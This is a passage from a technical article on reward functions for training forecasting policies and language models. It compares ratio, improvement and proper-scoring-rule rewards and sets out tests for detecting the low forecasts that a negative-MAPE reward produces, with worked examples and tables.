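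Subtracting the baseline's error from the policy's, as Lei and colleagues' reward does, leaves the best forecast unchanged. Dividing by the baseline's error can change the best forecast, because that error depends on the actual value. Outcomes close to the baseline forecast make the denominator small and so get more weight, which moves the policy's forecast towards the baseline or beyond it.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-Training Recipes for Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting*, use such a ratio. Their language model, trained with a recipe called PostTime, reads news and other text about a series and revises a forecast from TimesFM-2.5, a model that sees only numbers. The reward is

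$$r = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\text{error of the revised forecast}}{\text{error of the original forecast}}\right)$$

where both errors are mean absolute errors over 12 future values. (Their formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator.) A revision that changes nothing earns 0.5, a perfect one earns 1, and one that at least doubles the error earns 0.

The ice-cream seller shows what the ratio can do to the target. Suppose the original forecast is 60 tubs.

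| Forecast | Expected absolute error | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 | 0.65 |
| 60 (unchanged) | 58 | 0.50 |
| 100 (the median) | 50 | 0.49 |

The reward ranks the three forecasts in the reverse order of their absolute errors. On rainy days the original forecast misses by only 10 tubs, so doing better or worse than it on those days raises or lowers the reward a lot. Standard GRPO would cancel most of this distortion, as it does for single-value percentage errors, but not all of it, because of the clipping.

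Liu and colleagues chose the ratio for a different reason. A reward used in earlier work, exp(−error/10), has a fixed scale of 10, which suits some series and not others. For a series in the thousands, errors of 500 and 600 both give a reward of almost zero, and the policy learns nothing from a group that contains only such forecasts. In their comparison, the standard deviation of rewards within a group averaged 0.017 with the exponential reward, and 28.0% of groups had almost no variation. With the ratio, the figures were 0.072 and 4.7%.

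This is good evidence that a reward needs a scale suited to each series, but weaker evidence for dividing by the baseline's error, since a scale computed from past data would also have adapted to each series. The figures also measure variation in the reward, not accuracy. In the complete recipe, reinforcement learning lowered the normalised absolute error from 0.739 to 0.738 on kinds of series the model had trained on, and from 0.772 to 0.746 on new kinds. Most of the improvement over TimesFM-2.5 on the familiar kinds came from the earlier supervised stage.

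*CastFlow* (Pan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) combines an absolute reward with a baseline reward. Its agent gathers diagnostic evidence about a series, and a four-billion-parameter language model then refines an average of other models' forecasts. The absolute reward falls from 1 towards 0 as the squared error grows. The baseline reward is the average's squared error minus the refined forecast's, divided by a constant for the data set and clipped to between −0.5 and 0.5. Because the divisor is constant, the baseline reward avoids the distortion in the seller's example, except where it is clipped.

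They trained the model with four rewards and measured the squared error on test data:

| Data | Squared error only | Improvement only | Both | Absolute error only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian electricity prices | 549.4 | 551.8 | 546.9 | 552.6 |
| German electricity prices | 201.5 | 202.9 | 200.5 | 205.1 |
| Solar power | 17.26 | 17.07 | 16.90 | 17.19 |
| Transformer temperature | 8.09 | 8.10 | 8.00 | 8.02 |

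The combined reward did best on all four data sets, but the largest gap in any row is 2.3%. Pan and colleagues warn that small margins between single estimates in their main results do not establish a significant difference, and the same applies here. Removing the average of other models' forecasts raised the squared error by 28% for Belgian prices and 35% for German ones. For an agent that starts from a good forecast, the quality of that forecast can matter far more than the choice among sensible rewards.

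The model in *Learning Evidence-Grounded Reasoning for Context-Aware Time Series Forecasting* also revises a ready-made forecast. Its accuracy reward divides the errors by a scale and clips the absolute and squared parts at 4, so that one terrible forecast cannot dominate. A bonus of up to 0.1 goes to forecasts that beat the best of four simple methods, such as repeating the last value or copying the previous season. To earn any bonus, a forecast must have an error at least 5% lower, and to earn all of it, at least 25% lower. (The formula sets similar thresholds for the absolute gain.)

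Training without the bonus raised the normalised absolute error by 9% for electricity load, 7% for wind power and 19% for air quality. Training without the accuracy reward raised it by 63% to 85%, so the bonus was useful but could not replace a direct measure of error. The researchers also tried giving squared error more than the 10% weight they settled on, but this did not lower even the squared error on the test data.

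The scale in this reward is the standard deviation of the future values, or 5% of their average size if that is larger. Suppose tomorrow's load will either stay flat at 100 or swing between 50 and 150. The scale is 5 on the flat day and 50 on the other, so a miss of 10 units counts ten times as much on the flat day. Like MAPE, the reward gives extra weight to one kind of outcome. Here it favors quiet days, which may teach the policy to forecast fewer swings than it should. For their test results, the researchers used a single standard deviation for each series or data set, because a quiet window would otherwise inflate the errors. A fixed scale would prevent the same problem in the reward.

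### Scoring a whole distribution

If the forecast serves several decisions, the policy can output a distribution and earn a reward from the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Let *X* and *X*′ be two independent draws from the distribution *F* that the policy reports. The score is

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y) = \mathbb{E}|X-y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|$$

and lower is better. The first term measures how far the draws fall from the actual, and the second gives credit for spread, so that the policy does not lose by admitting uncertainty. If the ice-cream seller reports the true probabilities, the expected score is 66 − 33 = 33. If the seller reports 100 tubs with certainty, the score is just the absolute error, with an expected value of 50.

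CRPS also equals twice the pinball loss averaged over all quantile levels. If a policy writes out quantiles, for example at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, twice the average of the nine pinball losses approximates CRPS. To compare series of different sizes, the team can divide the loss by a constant from past data. According to *Error measures*, the M5 forecasting competition scaled the pinball loss for this purpose.

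A policy trained with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) has to output its whole forecast distribution in a single answer. If it samples a different number each time, its samples form a distribution, but each number is rewarded separately. The CRPS of a single number is its absolute error, so the policy gets the highest expected reward by answering with the median every time.

CRPS is one of many proper scoring rules. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) tests whether it matters which one is used. Turtel and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open language model, to give the probability of yes-or-no events in the news, such as whether two countries would sign a ceasefire by a certain date. The model read summaries of articles published before a cutoff date, and the reward depended on what happened afterwards. They used 7,076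 questions for training and 965 for testing.

The five training runs shared the same data, starting model, settings and number of steps, and differed only in the scoring rule. Turtel and colleagues used Dr. GRPO to preserve the scoring rules' incentives. They limited the probabilities to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so the worst logarithmic score for a readable answer was −6.9. They gave unreadable answers a score of −8.

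In the table, the Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0), and lower is better. The calibration gap is the average difference between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The last column gives the chance that an event that happened received a higher probability than one that did not.

| Training reward | Brier score | Log score | Calibration gap | Correct ordering |
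|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | −0.513 | 0.043 | 74.1% |
| Brier | 0.165 | −0.519 | 0.057 | 75.1% |
| Spherical | 0.168 | −0.527 | 0.054 | 73.5% |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | −0.522 | 0.045 | 73.7% |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | −0.554 | 0.095 | 73.7% |
| None (original model) | 0.186 | −0.559 | 0.110 | 72.5% |

All five rules improved the Brier score, and four of them ended with similar scores. Beta(8,8) did worse, especially in calibration. It is most sensitive to errors near 50%, but only 27% of the training events happened, so many of the honest probabilities must have been well below 50%. The model trained with it also wrote the longest answers, averaging 2,692 tokens, compared with 363 for the spherical rule.

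Scoring rules with the same optimum can train different forecasters because they penalize deviations from it differently. Suppose the true probability is 59% and the model says 50%. Its expected Brier score is 0.008 worse than if it had said 59%. The expected penalty is the same for a model that says 1% when the true probability is 10%. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty for the second error is about nine times as large as for the first. A model with limited training will first correct the errors with the largest penalties.

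The main comparison used one training run for each rule, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Turtel and colleagues repeated the logarithmic and Brier conditions with three random seeds each. The Brier-trained models had Brier scores between 0.1635 and 0.1682, a wider range than the gap between the best four rules in the table. On average, the models trained with the logarithmic rule had slightly better Brier scores, 0.1651 against 0.1662, and the ordering figures were identical.

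The Brier and logarithmic rewards differed more reliably in the kind of error they produced. Using a statistical model that splits the Brier score into bias, information and noise, the researchers found that the Brier reward produced forecasts that drew more information from the articles, while the logarithmic reward produced forecasts with less bias and less random variation. They suggest that a steady forecaster is preferable when someone acts on each forecast directly, and that a noisier but less biased one may work well when a team can average several forecasts.

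Some measures for numerical forecasts also share the same optimal forecast. The median minimizes expected absolute error, MASE and the pinball loss at 50%, while the mean minimizes expected squared error and its scaled version. Choosing between measures with the same optimum affects which mistakes the policy corrects first. The spread in results between Turtel's seeds suggests that a team should run each candidate several times before choosing one.

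### Meeting a contract that demands MAPE

A customer may insist on judging forecasts by MAPE even when the supplier needs other numbers for its own decisions. The supplier can serve both purposes by training a policy to output a distribution, using CRPS or pinball losses for the reward instead of negative MAPE. It can then compute the MAPE-optimal forecast, the (−1)-median, from that distribution for the customer.

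The earlier example had seven simulated values for next week's sales: 40, 60, 80, 100, 130, 180 and 250. Their mean, 120, goes into the budget. The 75% quantile, 180, sets the stock order if a shortage costs three times as much as a surplus. The MAPE-optimal forecast, 60, goes to the customer. All three come from the same policy, and if the contract later switches to another measure, the supplier can change one line of code without retraining the policy.

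The calculation depends heavily on the lower end of the distribution, because each value has a weight of 1/*y*. Suppose sales are lognormal with a median of 100 and σ = 1. The MAPE-optimal forecast is then 37. A policy that reports only the nine quantiles from 10% to 90% leaves out the lowest tenth of outcomes. Treating the nine values as equally likely gives a forecast of 59, which raises the expected MAPE from 68% to 76%. This is still better than forecasting the median, which would have an expected MAPE of 113%. Adding quantiles at 1% and 5%, or using a few thousand simulated values, would close most of the gap between 76% and 68%.

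The customer may also use the number for planning, and a forecast of 60 is half of what the supplier expects to sell. Sending the mean as well, with both numbers labeled, lets the customer score the forecast of 60 and use the mean for planning.

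## Testing a trained policy for low forecasts

Suppose a policy's MAPE falls from 50.5% to 38.3% during training. For a lognormal quantity with σ = 0.5, this happens if the policy learns nothing about the outcomes and moves from forecasting the mean to forecasting 31% below it. The same drop occurs if the policy keeps forecasting the mean but gains enough information to cut σ to 0.41. MAPE alone can't distinguish these two policies, though a warehouse manager would want only the better-informed one.

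Other accuracy measures can also miss a bias toward low forecasts. In the *Error measures* example of demand that alternates between 10 and 12 units, a constant forecast of 11 is right on average and has a mean absolute error of 1. A forecast that alternates between 9.5 and 11.5 is always half a unit too low, but its mean absolute error is only 0.5. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) recommends measuring bias with a signed error, because a very accurate model can still err consistently in one direction.

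Teams can also add to the bias after training. Many save several versions of a policy and deploy the one with the lowest validation MAPE. Tofallis's result about choosing between forecasting methods applies here too, so this choice favours versions that forecast low.

### The tests

Each test needs forecasts for cases that played no part in training or in choosing the policy.

| Test | Calculation | Sign of low forecasts |
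|---|---|---|
| 1. Mean signed error | Σ(*f* − *y*)/*n* | Clearly below zero |
| 2. Ratio of totals | Σ*f*/Σ*y* | Clearly below 1 |
| 3. Share of actuals above the forecast | (Cases with *y* > *f*, plus half of any exact hits)/*n* | Clearly above 50% |
| 4. The same figures by size of forecast | Tests 1 to 3 within groups of similar forecasts | A shortfall in some groups, even if the total looks right |
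| 5. Comparison with zero | Score a forecast of 0 for every case | The policy barely beats zero |
| 6. Rescaling | Score *c* × *f* for several constants *c* | Raising *c* above 1 worsens MAPE but improves other measures |

Some authors define the error as *y* − *f*, which reverses the sign in the first test, so a report should give its definition.

The mean signed error is rarely exactly zero, so the test needs a threshold for judging bias. *Error measures* describes the tracking signal, which is the running sum of the errors divided by the mean absolute error. As a rule of thumb, a signal consistently outside ±4 indicates bias. That limit suits a short monitoring window but not a long test. For an unbiased forecaster with independent, normally distributed errors, the signal's standard deviation is about 1.25√*n*, or 12.5 after 100 forecasts, so the signal would usually be outside the limit.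 Dividing the mean error by its standard error avoids this problem, and a result below −2 is reasonable evidence of low forecasts.

The ratio of totals expresses the same bias as a proportion. Averaging the signed percentage errors instead can get even the direction of the bias wrong, as Davydenko and Goodwin (2021) show in *Assessing point forecast bias across multiple time series*. They simulated 1,000 series of 36 lognormal values with σ = 0.5 and a mean of 168. For a forecast 30 units (18%) below the mean, the average percentage error indicated that forecasts were 5.5% too high. Small actuals inflate the positive percentage errors, as they do in MAPE.

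### How often the actual is higher

The share of actuals above the forecast is the easiest figure to compare with theory. For a lognormal quantity whose logarithm has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the logarithm of the MAPE-optimal forecast is μ − σ². This is σ standard deviations below the mean, so a share Φ(σ) of the actuals lies above the forecast.

| σ | Policy forecasts the mean | Policy forecasts the median | Policy forecasts the MAPE optimum |
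|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 46% | 50% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 50% | 69% |
| 1 | 31% | 50% | 84% |

The pass mark depends on what the policy should forecast. If sales have a long upper tail, a policy that correctly forecasts the mean will have fewer than half of the actuals above its forecasts, and one that correctly forecasts the median will have a ratio of totals below 1. Davydenko and Goodwin accordingly recommend matching the bias measure to the target. (Their simulation also gives 40% for the mean at σ = 0.5, although their table labels this as the rate of overestimation.)

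Another check works without knowing σ or assuming a lognormal. The percentage error is *f*/*y* − 1 when the forecast is too high and 1 − *f*/*y* when it is too low. At the (−1)-median of a continuous positive quantity, the *f*/*y* terms cancel on average, because that balance defines the (−1)-median. What remains is

$$\text{expected APE} = P(y>f)-P(y<f)$$

A policy has probably reached the MAPE optimum if its test MAPE is about equal to the share of actuals above its forecasts minus the share below. For example, a policy with a test MAPE of 38% meets this condition if 69% of actuals lie above its forecasts and 31% below. If the MAPE is much larger than the difference between the two shares, lowering every forecast by a small percentage would reduce the MAPE further. The check still works when some cases are more uncertain than others, because the MAPE and the two shares are all averages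 over cases.

With 400 independent forecasts, the standard error of the share is at most 2.5 percentage points. But forecasts for the same product in neighbouring weeks often miss in the same direction, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts. Davydenko and Goodwin suggest computing the share for each series and treating each series as one observation.

### Grouping by forecast, not by actual

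A ratio of totals close to 1 can hide large biases that cancel. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, gives the extreme example of a retailer that shuffles its forecasts at random among its products and still gets matching totals. Repeating the tests within groups can reveal such biases, but the groups must depend only on what the forecaster knew or said in advance.

Grouping forecasts by the actual value makes even a perfect forecaster look biased. The ice-cream seller's mean forecast is 110 tubs. That is 60 too high on rainy days, when 50 tubs sell, and 90 too low on sunny days, although the seller could not have known which day was coming. Tichy points out that every product with zero sales must have had a forecast that was too high, because nobody forecasts negative sales. If the seller's forecasts are grouped by their own size, sales on the days with a forecast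 of 110 tubs average 110, as they should.

In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) measured how badly grouping cases by outcome can mislead. In their simulation of 10,000 cases, one forecaster knew the mean of each outcome and another always added 2.5 to that mean. Over all cases, the first had a mean absolute error of 0.64 and the second 2.51. Among roughly the largest 5% of outcomes, the errors were 1.35 and 1.16, so the biased forecaster looked better.

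Grouping by product, region or forecast horizon is also safe. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for forecasting pharmaceutical sales, reports bias by series and by horizon because opposite errors in different regions can cancel out. For a policy trained on negative MAPE, the most useful groups separate steady cases from erratic ones, because the shortfall grows with uncertainty.

### Zero forecasts and rescaled forecasts

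A forecast of zero has a mean absolute error equal to the mean actual and a MAPE of 100%. A policy with a MAPE above 100% does worse than zero on MAPE, but small actuals may be the cause, as they were for the best-informed forecaster in Gneiting's simulation. A policy has probably learned to forecast zero if its MAPE is just under 100% and its ratio of total forecasts to total actuals is close to 0.

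Slow-selling products need longer tests. *Error measures* warns that they can have long runs of zero sales by chance, during which any positive forecast looks too high.

The rescaling test multiplies every forecast by constants such as 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.25 and recomputes each measure. *Error measures* describes how a forecaster judged on MAPE may be tempted to cut every forecast by, say, 10%. If cutting the policy's forecasts would no longer lower the MAPE, but raising them would lower the squared error, the policy is already lowering its forecasts in this way.

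### A worked audit

In this example, which uses invented data, a shop sells one item with steady sales and one with erratic sales, and nothing known in advance distinguishes one week from another. The policy started by forecasting 100 units a week for both items. Training with negative MAPE as the reward lowered its MAPE on these weeks from 64.9% to 34.8%.

| Item | Forecast after training | Actual sales in six test weeks |
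|---|---|---|
| Steady | 95 | 80, 90, 95, 100, 110, 125 |
| Erratic | 40 | 20, 40, 60, 100, 160, 220 |

The first four tests give these figures:

| Figure | Steady | Erratic | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean signed error | −5 | −60 | −32.5 |
| Ratio of totals | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.675 |
| Share of actuals above the forecast | 58% | 75% | 67% |
| MAPE | 11.2% | 58.4% | 34.8% |

Both items sell 100 units a week on average, so the policy's starting forecasts were right on average and its final ones are a third too low. Nearly all of the shortfall comes from the erratic item. Across both items, actual sales are above the forecast 67% of the time and below it 33% of the time (counting each exact hit as half above and half below). The difference of 33 points is close to the MAPE, as it should be near the MAPE optimum.

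Grouping by the actual would have given different results. The ratio of totals is 1.05 for the six smallest actuals, which looks harmless, and 0.50 for the six largest. The original forecasts of 100 had no bias, but this grouping would have given them ratios of 1.56 and 0.74.

A constant forecast of zero has a mean absolute error of 100 for each item. The policy easily beats this for the steady item, with an error of 11.7, but much less easily for the erratic one, with 66.7. Rescaling the erratic item's forecast gives:

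| Multiplier | Forecast | MAPE | Mean absolute error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 30 | 60% | 73.3 | 99.2 |
| 1 | 40 | 58% | 66.7 | 92.4 |
| 1.5 | 60 | 71% | 60.0 | 80.8 |
| 2.5 | 100 | 118% | 60.0 | 70.2 |
| 3 | 120 | 148% | 66.7 | 73.0 |

Only MAPE is best at a multiplier of 1. The erratic item's forecast is unfit for ordering stock and has the pattern that a reward of negative MAPE would produce. But twelve cases are too few to be sure, since the overall mean error is only 1.9 standard errors below zero. If 120 independent cases showed the same pattern, the mean error would be about six standard errors below zero.

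### Watching small actuals during training

A team can look for trouble before training ends by logging how much of each update comes from the smallest 1% of actuals. With the advantage *A* and the policy π as before, the share is

$$S=\frac{\sum_{\text{smallest }1\%}|A_i|\,\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(f_i\mid x_i)\rVert}{\sum_{\text{all cases}}|A_i|\,\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(f_i\mid x_i)\rVert}$$

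where the double bars denote the length of the gradient. If every actual had equal influence, *S* would be about 1%. Suppose that 1% of actuals are 1, the rest are 100, and the sampled forecasts are equally spread in every case. The smallest 1% then supply about 50% of the total. A cheaper version leaves out the gradients and uses the squared advantages, which measure the variance of the rewards around their baselines. By that measure the smallest 1% supply 99%.

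The log should record the advantages used in the update. For single-value forecasts, standard GRPO cancels the effect of the actual value, so raw rewards would indicate a problem that the update doesn't have. A team can also log the share of groups in which the rewards hardly vary, as Liu and colleagues did.

It is also useful to split a finished model's errors the same way. *Towards High Performance, Portability, and Productivity* (2020) trained neural networks to predict how long programs run. The 30% of test cases with the shortest running times contributed about 80% of the overall MAPE. In one test on a graphics processor, the MAPE was 128% for those cases, 15% for the rest and 49% overall. The researchers dropped the shortest 30% from their reported figures, but removing such cases after training does not undo their effect on what a policy learned.

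### Finding the cause

A policy can forecast low for reasons unrelated to its reward. If demand has grown by 10% since the training data ended, and the policy doesn't account for that growth, its forecasts will be too low under any reward. Sales records can understate demand when stock runs out. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) found in *FreshRetailNet-50K* that the stockout rate at 898 Chinese grocery stores rose from under 2% after the morning delivery to 26% by 8 p.m. Estimating the missing demand before training reduced the average underestimate from 7.37% to almost zero.

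Every test above can also fail to detect low forecasts when limited stock capped sales, because forecasts that match recorded sales look unbiased. The tests need estimates of demand, or at least a separate result for periods when stock did not run out.

To isolate the reward's effect, a team can retrain the policy with negative absolute error and keep everything else the same, including the data, starting model, number of steps, penalties and normalisation method. Using several random seeds for each reward shows how much the bias varies by chance. For a lognormal quantity with σ = 0.5 and a missed trend that lowers every forecast by 10%, the ratio of totals would be about 0.62 with negative MAPE and 0.79 with negative absolute error. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives 0.78, the same as without the trend, so the reward accounts for forecasts being 22% below the median and the trend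 accounts for the rest of the shortfall from the median. This division needs only the two policies' total forecasts, so errors in the test actuals cannot distort it.

Absolute error also gives larger series more weight. *SPADE-S* (2025) shows that if every series has the same relative error, each one's influence on an absolute-error loss is proportional to its size. A difference between the two policies could then come from the extra weight on large products. Dividing each product's absolute error by its average past sales removes most of this extra weight and keeps the rewards on a similar scale, so a fixed penalty has roughly the same strength in both runs.

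If the policy makes single-value forecasts and learns through standard GRPO, the two rewards give the same advantages, so any difference after retraining should be due to chance. Low forecasts must then have another cause. No published experiment appears to have compared signed errors under the two rewards in this way.

### Correcting the forecasts or retraining

The quickest repair is to multiply every forecast by total actuals divided by total forecasts, computed on validation data. This works if all the cases are about equally uncertain and stay that way. For lognormal sales with σ = 0.5 in every case, multiplying by 1.45 turns MAPE-optimal forecasts into forecasts of the mean.

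In the audit, the factor is 1,200/810, or 1.48. It raises the steady item's forecast from 95 to 141 and the erratic item's from 40 to 59. The totals now match, but the steady item's forecast is 41% too high and the erratic item's is 41% too low. A separate factor for each item would fix both, if each item has enough history and does not become more or less predictable.

Davydenko and Goodwin describe a more flexible correction by Henri Theil, who fitted a straight line to past data, *y* = *a* + *bf*, and used it to adjust later forecasts. This correction assumes that past biases will persist. On the audit data, the line is flat at 100, which is right for both items. But suppose the shop adds an item that sells exactly 40 units every week. The policy correctly forecasts 40 for it, but also forecasts 40 for the erratic item, which averages 100. No correction that uses only the forecast can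 be right for both, because the forecasts don't distinguish them. A multiplier also can't correct a forecast of zero, because the result is still zero.

Oreshkin, Dudek and colleagues (2020), in *N-BEATS neural network for mid-term electricity load forecasting*, corrected for low forecasts during training. They forecast monthly electricity demand in 35 European countries using a pinball loss on percentage errors. Ordinary MAPE corresponds to setting the loss's parameter τ to 0.5, and a higher τ counteracts low forecasts. They suggest adjusting τ on validation data and report significantly less bias than ten other methods.

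A single value of τ still cannot suit cases with different uncertainty. For a lognormal quantity, the value that makes the forecast equal the mean is Φ(1.5σ), which is 0.77 at σ = 0.5. With τ fixed at 0.77, forecasts would be about 9% above the mean at σ = 0.2 and 53% below it at σ = 1. This matters less for national electricity demand than for a shop where some products sell steadily and others erratically.

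Retraining with an error measure that is minimized by the number the business needs is safer than multiplying the forecasts by a correction factor, because the policy can then use all the information it has about each case. Retraining also changes what the policy learns, whereas a multiplier raises the forecasts but cannot restore a holiday pattern that training on small actual values suppressed. If retraining has to wait, separate correction factors for steady and erratic products are a reasonable stopgap, as long as the tests are repeated on newer data than was used to set the factors.
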